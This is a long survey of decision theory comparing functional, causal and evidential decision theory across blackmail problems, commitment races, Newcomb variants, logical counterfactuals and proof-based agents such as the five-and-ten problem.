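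More generally, an FDT agent refuses when the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the harm. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a researcher threatens an artificial agent with a $150 million loss and demands $100 million, so refusing is the better policy at any error rate below two in three. In Schwarz's version, paying $1 would save the agent from ruin. He thinks she should obviously pay, and that what would have happened to a different kind of person is irrelevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT also recommends paying unless the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Below that rate, FDT recommends refusing, and Schwarz disagrees with it for the same reason that MacAskill and Demski disagree about Bomb.

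A CDT agent who expects a blackmailer to study her tomorrow will bind herself today to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein designed another problem, retro blackmail, to show that this isn't always enough. In this problem, a researcher already has a copy of an artificial agent's original source code and will use it to predict whether the agent would pay. Before he decides whether to make the threat, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

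A CDT agent turns this chance down. The researcher is reasoning about the old code, and nothing the agent does to itself now can causally affect that reasoning. If the old code would lead to a rewrite, the agent is safe whether or not it rewrites itself. If not, the threat will come and the agent will want to be free to pay. Depending on its expectations, it might even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Choosing a whole policy in advance makes no difference if the agent still evaluates policies by their causal effects. For the choice to help, the agent must also recognise that the researcher is predicting this very decision and that the prediction will match it.

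The problem may seldom arise for people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that nobody has modelled a human being closely enough to predict in advance whether she will commit herself. On that view, committing early gives a person nearly everything FDT would.

### A threat made to everyone

If the blackmailer starts the program without predicting anything, her threat is independent of the agent's choice, so an FDT agent's graph has no arrow from F(letter) to the letter or to the program. The agent must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and she pays the $1,000, as CDT and EDT agents do. FDT therefore recommends giving in to some threats.

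| | Does the letter depend on the forecast? | Does the harm depend on the forecast? | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Yes | No | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail | Yes | Yes | Pay | Pay | Refuse if errors are below 0.1% |
| Unconditional threat | No | No | Pay | Pay | Pay |

An agent may not know which sort of blackmailer wrote to her. Suppose that each agent has one potential blackmailer, that a share *u* of blackmailers send a threat whether or not they expect payment, and that the rest send one only when they correctly expect the agent to pay. All of them send the same letter. An agent with a policy of paying loses $1,000 every time, while one with a policy of refusing loses *u* × $1,000,000 on average. Paying is therefore the better policy when *u* is above 0.1%.

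The threshold falls if the blackmailers who make predictions are sometimes wrong. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs nearly $900, and paying becomes the better policy once about one blackmailer in ten thousand threatens everybody.

Suppose that *u* is 0.05% and the forecasts are perfect, so the agent's policy is to refuse. If she does get a letter, she can infer that it came from someone who threatens everybody, because anyone who made a forecast would have left her alone. She should still refuse, because if she paid whenever she drew this inference, the blackmailers who make forecasts would foresee it and send her the same letter.

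It can also be hard to say whether a threat is unconditional. A blackmailer who learns that FDT agents give in to unconditional threats has a reason to start making them. She might delete her forecasting software, announce it, and write to everyone. But if she did this because she expected her targets to give in, her threat still depended on a forecast, and an FDT agent has a reason to refuse. The agent needs to know why she stopped forecasting, and she is unlikely to explain that honestly in her letter.

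### The blackmailer as a player

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule and her motives play no part, but a blackmailer has aims. Some defenders of FDT think this makes its advice about blackmail less strange, because an agent facing a predictor with aims is playing a game against her.

Predicting what an agent *will* do is different from predicting what the agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise. Newcomb's predictor needs only the first kind of forecast, but a blackmailer needs the second, because she wants to know how the agent would respond to a letter she may decide not to send. Players in ordinary games routinely make this second kind of forecast. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Responders often reject very unequal splits, so proposers learn to make fairer offers based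 on how they expect responders would react to lower ones.

Mechanical blackmail can be analysed in the same way. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if she does not. If she thinks the agent will pay with probability *q*, the threat is worth making only when

q × $1,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,000,

so *q* must be above about 99.9%. An agent can therefore deter a well-informed blackmailer by refusing just 1% of the time.

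The game has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only her own strategy. In one, the blackmailer makes the threat and the agent pays. In the other, the agent would refuse, so the blackmailer makes no threat. Game theorists usually discard the second, because an agent who has received the threat does better by paying. But if the blackmailer can foresee the agent's policy, the agent is in effect moving first and does best by adopting a policy of refusing.

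The same approach turns Bomb into a ransomware attack. An extortionist can lock a company's data and demand $100 to release it. A failed attack costs her money, so she attacks only companies she expects to pay. She almost always leaves a company alone if it has a policy of refusing, but she rarely misjudges one, and then the company loses its data. Few people would find that policy mad, and players in many games accept a loss in one branch to gain in the others.

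The analogy explains why an intelligent agent might *want* a policy of refusing, but it does not answer MacAskill. Giving his predictor a motive does not change the agent's payoffs, and the company whose data is locked can still pay the $100. Whether the company should honour a policy that no longer benefits it is an old dispute about commitment in game theory, and calling the problem a game does not settle it.

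Treating the predictor as a player also raises a difficulty for FDT. The agent gains from a policy of refusing because the blackmailer forecasts that policy and adapts to it. If the agent instead forecasts the blackmailer's policy and adapts, the blackmailer has the advantage. She can expect payment if she is known to be committed to carrying out her threat whatever the agent's policy. Each side therefore wants to settle its policy before the other starts to think about it.

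### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) described this as a race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He calls agents both "bullies" and "cowards" if they choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve.

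According to Kokotajlo, the race to commit depends on the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes up her mind, which need not match the order in time. An agent who thinks carefully about her opponent may discover that the opponent is already committed, and will then want to yield. She might have done better by committing before she thought about the opponent. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents of this kind have a reason to do it early, while they still know little.

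Some numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins $1,000 from her. If both swerve, no money changes hands, and a crash costs each of them $10,000. A driver can either commit to going straight or wait, swerving if the other has committed. Two drivers who both wait will both swerve. Let *d* be her prior probability that the other driver will wait:

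- Commit: d × $1,000 − (1 − d) × $10,000
- Wait: −(1 − d) × $1,000

Committing is better when *d* is above 90%. If each driver is 95% sure that the other will wait, committing is the best policy by each driver's own prior, so both commit and they crash.

Fair-minded agents can end up in the same position. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. They use different standard formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lead them into a war that neither wanted. He was not certain that the problem would be serious, though by 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. He also recalls that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he could not bind himself to it.

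In a comment on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objects to the picture of updateless agents as afraid to learn. He writes that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she responds to new information in the way her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees and says he was caricaturing. His real concern is how far an agent should let her actions depend on what she learns about others. The more they depend on it, the better she can avoid crashes, but the easier she is to exploit. The best compromise depends on her prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

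Greater intelligence may not solve this. Soto compares beating a human at Go, which gets easier as a player improves, with beating a copy of oneself, which does not. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to get a larger share.

One proposed defence is to reject greedy demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. If the other considers $5 fair, she can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The greedy player then expects slightly less than $5, and would have done better to ask for $5.

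This policy deters anyone who knows about it before making a demand. In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), one commenter expects intelligent agents to solve the problem in roughly this way. The agenda's author replies that a threatener may have committed earlier, on a mistaken guess about how the target would respond. The target's actual policy did not influence that guess, so for an FDT agent the threat is much like an unconditional one. The author also doubts that FDT, as usually defined, tells an agent never to give in.

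The agenda gives an example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. It proposes "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. It does not try to get the agents to agree on a fair split. For example, an agent could come to care about some harmless event as much as it cares about a real harm. A blackmailer could then gain as much by threatening the harmless event, and would do less damage if she carried out the threat. The agents would make the same demands as before, but failed negotiations would do less harm.

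Agents still have to want such an arrangement, and they may refuse it if they expect less harmful conflict to encourage the other side to demand more. The harmless substitute may also work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) made the simpler proposal that each side should avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but he still thought the plan might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

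## Telling a prediction of the agent from a mere correlation

An FDT agent who receives a blackmail letter needs to know whether the sender predicted her reply. Newcomb's problem raises a similar question, because a predictor can be right about her without having modelled how she decides. MacAskill argues that FDT gives her no way to tell which correlations reflect a prediction of her own decision. How serious this is depends partly on how strongly a prediction must depend on her decision before it changes what she chooses.

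### How much dependence is enough

Let *d* be the increase in the chance of a full box when the output of the agent's decision function changes from "two boxes" to "one box". In her hypotheticals, taking one box gains her *d* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

d × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which is true when *d* is above 0.001. If a predictor models her decision function and is right 99% of the time, *d* is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If the contents of the box are an independent event, *d* is zero and she takes both boxes, however closely the contents correlate with her choice.

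The threshold is low because the prize is a thousand times what she gives up. With a prize of $10,000, the threshold would be 0.1. At the usual stakes, even a crude forecast is enough to favor one-boxing if it depends on her decision function. If a predictor follows her reasoning just well enough to be right 51% of the time, *d* is 0.02 and one-boxing is worth $19,000 more than two-boxing.

An EDT agent instead uses the difference between the chance that the box is full given that she takes one box and the chance that it is full given that she takes two. An FDT agent counts only the part of that difference that comes from her decision function.

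### Scots and English

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. Another predictor might go by the agent's past actions. A third might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or has anything like a representation of it.

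MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, and a predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. FDT would presumably treat these predictors' success as a mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing. So FDT would two-box in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. FDT's defenders could reply that the predictions depend on the agent's decision in the relevant sense. MacAskill answers that nobody can check this without an account of the dependence, and that until one exists FDT is only a "promissory note".

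In the nationality example, though, an agent normally knows whether she is Scottish. If she also knows how the predictor treats Scots, she can work out what is in the box before she chooses, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. An EDT agent would then take both boxes too. Neal makes this point about a published story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Neal concludes that she does not face a Newcomb problem.

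She does face one if she knows she is Scottish but has no idea what Scots usually do. Her own choice is then evidence of theirs, so EDT can recommend taking one box. FDT's recommendation depends on whether other Scots would have chosen differently if her decision function had a different output.

Demski supposes that 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and that the tale is part of the reason the agent takes two boxes. He thinks that if her reasoning had led her to take one box instead, that 10% might have done the same. He adds that a shift of 10% may be too small to change the forecast.

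Whether it is too small depends on the predictor's rule. If the chance that she fills a Scot's box equals the share of Scots who take one box, *d* is 0.1 and one-boxing is worth $99,000 more than two-boxing. If she fills every Scot's box whenever most Scots take one box, and the agent knows that the share is either 70% or 80% depending on the fairy-tale readers, *d* is zero. An agent who doesn't know the share should set *d* to the probability that these readers determine whether most Scots take one box. One-boxing is better if that probability is above one in a thousand.

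Demski is also willing to take two boxes against some weak predictors. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the box's contents, from functional ones, in which the contents depend on the decision function. The transparent version is functional but not evidential, since the agent can see the million. He expects other problems to be evidential but not functional, and he would two-box in those. Vaniver similarly favors taking one box if the predictor uses features you can control by deciding, and two if she uses features you can't, such as where you were born. Even so, Demski feels that FDT two-boxes more often than it should. He treats MacAskill's examples as extra requirements for a future theory of logical counterfactuals.

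MacAskill is right that FDT loses some support because of this, at least from people who would take one box just because one-boxers end up rich. The low threshold also creates a practical difficulty. Suppose a predictor uses group statistics and is right 80% of the time, so the box is 60 percentage points more likely to be full for one-boxers than for two-boxers. If more than a six-hundredth of that gap comes from people who share the agent's reasoning, *d* is above 0.001 and she should take one box. To be confident in two-boxing, she would have to measure shared reasoning more precisely than anyone knows how to.

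### Traits that shape the decision

The green box affects the agent's impulses, so it may change what she does without changing what FDT recommends. Soares and Levinstein discuss two problems in which a trait is connected to the decision in a similar way.

In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007), an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would much prefer a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would rather live among psychopaths than die. A deliberational CDT agent treats whether she is a psychopath as fixed. But the more she leans towards pressing, the more likely it seems that she is one, so she ends up nearly certain that she will refrain, though she may still press occasionally.

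Soares and Levinstein assume that a psychopath is simply someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Since the agent's decision function determines how she would act, it also determines whether she is a psychopath. An FDT agent therefore reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, so she always refrains.

This answer depends on what psychopathy is. Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth $1,000 to her, that dying would cost her $1,000,000, and that she has a 0.05% chance of being a psychopath if she refrains. If psychopathy is a brain condition that would be the same whatever her decision function concluded, the chance is also 0.05% if she presses, and pressing is worth about $500. If the chance is instead higher when her decision function outputs "press", an increase of only about 0.05 percentage points is enough to make her refrain.

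Joyce's Murder Lesion is harder for FDT. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot and cares only whether shooting would leave her country better off. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake.

| | Lesion (20% of people) | No lesion (80% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who shoot | 80%, and all miss | 10%, and all hit |
| Value of shooting | −30 | 10 |
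| Value of refraining | 0 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so an EDT agent values shooting at about −16.7 and refrains. In the whole population, 20% have the lesion, and at that rate shooting is worth 2. A deliberational CDT agent starts with that 20% as her probability of having the lesion, raises it as she leans towards shooting, and settles at 25%, where both options are worth 0. Soares and Levinstein say that she then shoots 25% of the time however strong the correlation is. That is correct when the correlation is nearly perfect, and she then averages −7.5, but with Joyce's figures she would shoot about 32% of the time.

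An FDT agent can't just replace the act in the CDT graph with F, FDT's output, because the graph would then have an arrow from the lesion to F. That output is the result of a fixed calculation, which a lesion cannot change. The lesion must influence the act by some other route, which Joyce's description does not specify.

Soares and Levinstein suggest one. Each person has one of two built-in algorithms. One shoots automatically with probability *y*, the other refrains automatically with probability *y*, and the rest of the time both do what FDT recommends. The lesion makes the first algorithm more likely. FDT's recommendation therefore makes a difference only with probability 1 − *y*. In those cases the chance of a lesion is 20% whatever FDT recommends, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Over all cases, recommending "shoot" adds

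(1 − y) × 2 = 2 − 2y

compared with recommending "refrain". This is positive unless the wiring always overrides FDT, so FDT recommends shooting.

Here *d* is the increase in the chance of a lesion when FDT's output changes to "shoot". In the cases that FDT controls, shooting is worth 2 − 40*d*, so the agent should refrain if *d* is above 0.05. Soares and Levinstein stipulate that *d* is zero in their version.

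Their version also fails to reproduce Joyce's figures. If everyone has one of these algorithms and FDT recommends shooting, no value of *y* yields a shooting rate of 80% among people with the lesion and only 10% among the others. The figures fit if FDT recommends refraining and *y* is 0.9. A defender of FDT could suppose that the figures come from people who follow some other theory when their wiring leaves them free to choose.

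Soares and Levinstein accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who refrain, but they blame factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers say much the same about their empty boxes. Both defences depend on what the agent's choice can be said to influence, so we cannot decide between them from average results alone.

### Neal's route from the lesion to the predictor

In 2026, Neal argued that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. He uses four problems, each a little closer to Newcomb's. The first is the ordinary smoking lesion, and the second is his own version, in which the lesion affects people's decision rule. Everyone in the second problem wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, so the lesion can only produce the correlation by inclining people towards a rule that recommends smoking.

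Neal compares this to noticing that people one considers rational get cancer more often than people one considers irrational. He thinks it would be absurd to try to avoid cancer by acting in ways one considers irrational. He also observes that an EDT agent would pay for a test for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result. A CDT agent would smoke without paying for the test, and so would an FDT agent, provided the lesion does not depend on her decision function.

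In the "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. She has found out what share of a population, such as the adults of Toronto, would take one box. If more than half would, she fills the opaque box for every participant. Otherwise, she leaves it empty for all of them. The participants know only that the share is either 80% or 20%.

Suppose that an agent initially thinks the two shares equally likely and considers herself a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, she should become 80% confident that most people do the same, because

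(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

An EDT agent therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But everyone in Toronto finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers there always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The usual taunt that one-boxers are richer doesn't apply, and Neal concludes that the agent should take both boxes.

An FDT agent may disagree. Suppose some share of Torontonians use her decision function. Changing the function's output would change the majority only if that share were above 30%. If she thinks the probability of this is more than one in a thousand, *d* is above 0.001 and she takes one box. Neal compares one-boxers and two-boxers in the same city, whereas she compares a Toronto in which everyone who shares her function takes one box with one in which they all take two.

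Neal last considers a predictor who uses statistics about many categories of people. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in what they eat, which books they have read and how well they reason. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but the agent has little idea why. Neal argues that two-boxing is best whichever explanation is true, so it is also best when she doesn't know the explanation.

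FDT also recommends taking both boxes if the forecast relies on spaghetti or church membership. But Neal's list of differences between people also includes their skill at logical reasoning and the examples of deliberation they have encountered. A forecast based on these might depend on the agent's decision function, in which case FDT would recommend taking one box. Neal's claim that two-boxing is best under every explanation assumes that only causal effects matter, which an FDT agent denies.

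Neal's CDT agent takes one box only if the predictor simulates her thoughts, because she may then be the conscious simulation herself. He gives her a 50% chance of being the simulation and assumes that, if she is, she would care about the real person. Taking one box instead of two costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, for an average gain of $499,500. Under CDT, she would still take one box if her chance of being the simulation were only slightly above 0.1%.

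On this account, consciousness partly plays the role that subjunctive dependence plays in FDT. Neal would treat an unconscious simulation like a prediction from statistics, and take both boxes. He would therefore choose differently for two simulations that made the same forecast by the same steps if only one of them was conscious. An FDT agent would take one box in both cases, because *d* is the same.

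Neal cites Yudkowsky and Soares, who follow neither EDT nor CDT, as exceptions to the wide agreement that one should take both boxes when both are transparent.

### A sudden switch in advice

MacAskill uses a series of cases to argue that FDT draws an arbitrary line. In the first, a physical condition, like the lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. No predictor is involved, so FDT recommends two-boxing. He then adds a person who examines the condition, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and therefore puts the money in. He expects FDT to switch to one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that the same cause now works through another person.

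There are many cases in between. The person might understand what she is doing only partly, or not at all. Or the condition itself might gradually become more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

Vaniver doubts that adding the person would change FDT's advice. If the person merely reads off a condition that would be the same whatever the agent decided, *d* is still zero, and FDT recommends two boxes with or without her. How well she understands her job makes no difference. This argument covers the cases that vary her understanding, but not the cases where the condition gradually becomes a model of the agent.

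Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected utility has sudden switches. If one option is worth 1 and another 0.999, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. CDT's advice can switch even when nothing relevant to EDT has changed. Suppose a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in. A slight change in the coin's bias can then reverse CDT's advice without changing how her acts correlate with the outcomes.

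This is a good reply if *d* rises smoothly along the series. The advice then switches at 0.001, where the two options are equally good. Two-boxing is better by $100 at 0.0009, and one-boxing by the same amount at 0.0011, so an agent who slightly misjudges the switching point loses little.

This reply is weak if a system either computes the agent's decision function or doesn't, because *d* could then jump from zero to 0.98 between neighbouring cases. A minute physical difference would change one-boxing from $1,000 worse to $979,000 better. An agent who was unsure whether a system modelled her could smooth out the jump by using probabilities, but only if there is a fact about whether it does. If she gave it a probability *c* of modelling her, *d* would be 0.98*c*, and she would switch to one box once *c* passed about one in a thousand.

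### Two calculators with opposite signs

MacAskill denies that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The foreign calculator may work out each answer and then reverse its sign, in which case the two run different algorithms. Or the minus sign may mean "positive" in that country, in which case they run the same algorithm in different notation.

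MacAskill argues that nothing about the machines themselves determines whether they compute the same function, because they are just two physical processes whose displays people can interpret as they like. The same would be true of the agent and a predictor's simulation of her. FDT would therefore recommend one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

One reader replied that an agent can use the relevant similarity and ignore the rest. If she thinks in English and her simulation outputs "deux boîtes", she can still see that the two outputs correspond, just as she can ignore differences in weight or power consumption. This seems right about the calculators. If the sum had a different answer, both displays would change, however anyone reads the minus sign. Similarly, *d* depends on whether the box would be full, and translating the simulation's output does not change that.

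MacAskill believes that the problem also affects attempts to define dependence between different algorithms, and he gives a stronger example. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping matches the system's states to the algorithm's steps, and a great many mappings are possible. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine a different economy when she imagined choosing differently. The difference in the economy could easily matter more than the contents of a box.

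Demski concedes the point about the economy. He calls it one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and says that a successful account must not have this consequence. He nevertheless gives several reasons to keep looking:

- Bayesians already accept that an agent's probabilities are partly subjective, and logical counterfactuals could be subjective in the same way. He grants that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.
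- Anyone who thinks that minds are computations already needs facts about which computation a system runs, for example to say whether an animal is suffering.
- A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers. Learning this kind of dependence may therefore be no harder than learning causes.

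The argument about minds will persuade only people who hold that view of minds, and it shows that they need an answer but doesn't give one. The comparison with probability is also incomplete, because Bayesians have a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, while FDT has no agreed rule for revising *d*. Some formal methods do calculate dependence between simple programs, though.

Schwarz suggests that the agent could imagine being the kind of agent who chooses differently, rather than imagining that a mathematical function has a different output. This avoids one difficulty, since such agents could exist, but she would still need to know what else to change. A smoker with the lesion who imagines being the kind of person who abstains must decide whether that person has the lesion, which is what *d* was meant to determine.

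### A pragmatic definition

In July 2026 a "pragmatic" definition of FDT offered a way to proceed without a general theory of when two algorithms are the same. An agent who follows it takes four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and the expected utility of that act.
2. She looks for processes in the world that match her own decision process once she relabels the inputs and outputs.
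3. For each match, she finds the response that would be best if her choice also set the output of the other process. She allows for the chance that the match is not real, in which case the world behaves as CDT assumes.
4. She adopts the best of these responses if it beats CDT's act, and otherwise she follows CDT.

An agent can find matches between decision procedures by ordinary methods, such as comparing source code or feeding two systems many inputs and trying to make them disagree. If a predictor claims a good record, she can run randomised trials to see whether it is responding to people's decisions or to something like a gene. A match can also be partial. For example, two negotiators might react the same way to a low offer but have nothing else in common.

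This handles the calculators easily, since they match once she swaps the signs. It also gives a practical answer about the economy. Someone who knows what the economy did can always invent a mapping that fits, but it would probably fail on new inputs. Nobody has proposed a match with the economy that an agent could test and profit from.

Under the definition, an agent takes two boxes against a weak predictor who relies on a gene or on nationality. Her choice can also switch suddenly, in more cases than MacAskill described. For example, she takes one box against a predictor who simulates her, but if she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box there and two in reality.

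Its treatment of a perceptive human predictor is less convincing. It proposes that the agent should usually take both boxes, because a person's gut instinct is limited. But if the predictor is right 60% of the time because he has some sense of how she reasons, then *d* is 0.2 and one-boxing is worth $199,000 more. Limited insight is a reason to two-box only if *d* is below 0.001.

An agent who follows the comparison in the last step literally can also end up switching back and forth. Suppose she expects to take one box and knows that an infallible simulator has already made its forecast. She is sure that the opaque box is full, so CDT values taking both boxes at $1,001,000. That is more than the $1,000,000 she would get from the matched response, so she switches to two boxes. Once she expects to take two, she is sure that the opaque box is empty and CDT's act is worth only $1,000, so she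 switches back. To avoid this, she has to evaluate CDT's act under the match as well, so that two-boxing is worth $1,000 whatever she expects to do.

A causal decision theorist could accept all the tests and still object to the third step. She can agree that the simulation's output always matches her choice, but deny that she should treat yesterday's output as set by her choice. An agent can use tests to learn how reliable a match is, but she needs a separate argument for letting the other process vary when she compares her options.

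## Computing what depends on one's own decision: proofs, logical uncertainty and unequal computing power

A program that follows FDT has to work out how a forecast would change if its own output were different. Its code and inputs determine that output, so considering any other output means supposing something mathematically false. Researchers call this a logical counterfactual.

### Why FDT needs logical counterfactuals

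Causal decision theorists have an easier task. In the structural equation models that Sjölander uses, an equation determines each variable. To suppose that a smoker had abstained, they delete the equation for smoking, set the variable to "no" and leave the other equations alone. The result describes a coherent world in which something outside the model intervened. An FDT agent needs to do the same to a function's output, but that output is a mathematical fact, and nothing could intervene on it.

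In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to picture the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he expects them to be radically different there. Alternatively, every statement might be true there, because anything follows from a contradiction. In either case, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, which has no value and so doesn't help an agent choose between boxes.

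Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. But they think the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is a contradiction. This comparison works only while the agent doesn't know its own output, because the mathematician doesn't know which of her suppositions is impossible. A program that can prove what it will do can tell which supposition is impossible.

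They also consider avoiding the problem in a way much like Schwarz's, by having the agent imagine using a different decision function. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine that this model behaved like the replacement function, which again means supposing that a fixed function had a different output.

Ideally, FDT would have an operator that took any logical sentence and returned what the probabilities would be if that sentence were true. Nobody knows how to define one, so FDT has to be given a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

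According to Soares and Fallenstein, a method for drawing these graphs would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even when it was written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to handle partial copies, such as an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein therefore turned to an approach that needs no graph.

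### Searching for proofs

In proof-based UDT, the environment is a program, E, which computes the outcome. The agent's program, A, appears inside E, possibly several times. To evaluate a policy, the agent looks for a proof that if A outputs that policy, then E outputs a certain outcome. The proof uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If E contains a copy of A written in different code, the proof must show that both give the same output, so the agent needs no separate method for finding copies.

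The version that Soares and Fallenstein give works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the policies and look for a proof that "if A outputs this policy, E outputs this outcome".
3. Adopt the first policy for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is none, move on to the next outcome.
5. If there is no proof for any outcome, adopt the policy that comes first in the alphabet.

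They apply the algorithm to retro blackmail, in which a researcher predicts from an agent's source code whether it would pay him $100 million to avert a loss of $150 million. The best outcome is to lose nothing. There is no proof that paying leads to that outcome, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. There is a proof that refusing does, because the copy of the agent that the researcher examines would also refuse, and he would then make no threat. The algorithm therefore returns "refuse".

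No computer could run this procedure as written, because it may have to establish that no proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are trying to define the best policy rather than build a practical program. A more serious worry is that a logical implication is a poor substitute for a counterfactual, since "If A outputs *x*, then E outputs *y*" is true whenever A does not output *x*.

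### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that face an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, show how this can go wrong in a very easy choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Its program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

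where U is the money it receives. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to take the $10, but if it searches for long enough it always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove the sentence itself. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs:

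1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find the proof, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because an implication with a false "if" part is always true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can check all of this from the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

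Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More time to think would not help, since the proof contains no errors.

They admit that this example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. An agent that looked for any proof comparing the two bills, starting with the shortest, would find the obvious one and take the $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they get hardly any longer as the environment becomes more complicated. In an environment that is hard to trace, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

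### Repairing the proof search

Vladimir Nesov suggested the usual repair, called "playing chicken with the universe". Before looking at consequences, the agent searches for a proof that it will not perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act immediately. PA could then prove both that the agent doesn't perform the act and, by tracing the program, that it does. So if PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof.

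This rule removes the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. In the environment's code, taking the $10 yields $10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields $0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the rule guarantees that PA cannot prove that. An agent with a time limit has to search somewhat longer for proofs about its own acts than for proofs about their consequences, or it may miss the contradiction.

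Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids the mistake in another way. It acts on a single implication and makes the "if" part true by adopting the policy, so the outcome it has proved does follow, provided that PA proves only truths. The program that took the $5 also relied on a second implication, about an act it never performed. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing in 2014 that UDT, when it reasons about itself, gets the best outcome that it can prove to follow from any policy.

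The guarantee doesn't extend to an outsider who uses the procedure to advise a different program. Suppose a program always outputs Low, and the outputs High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Medium, so it also proves that if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. The procedure may then recommend Medium over High. Soares and Fallenstein question whether it makes sense to ask what such a program should output, since it has no more options than a rock with "Low" written on it.

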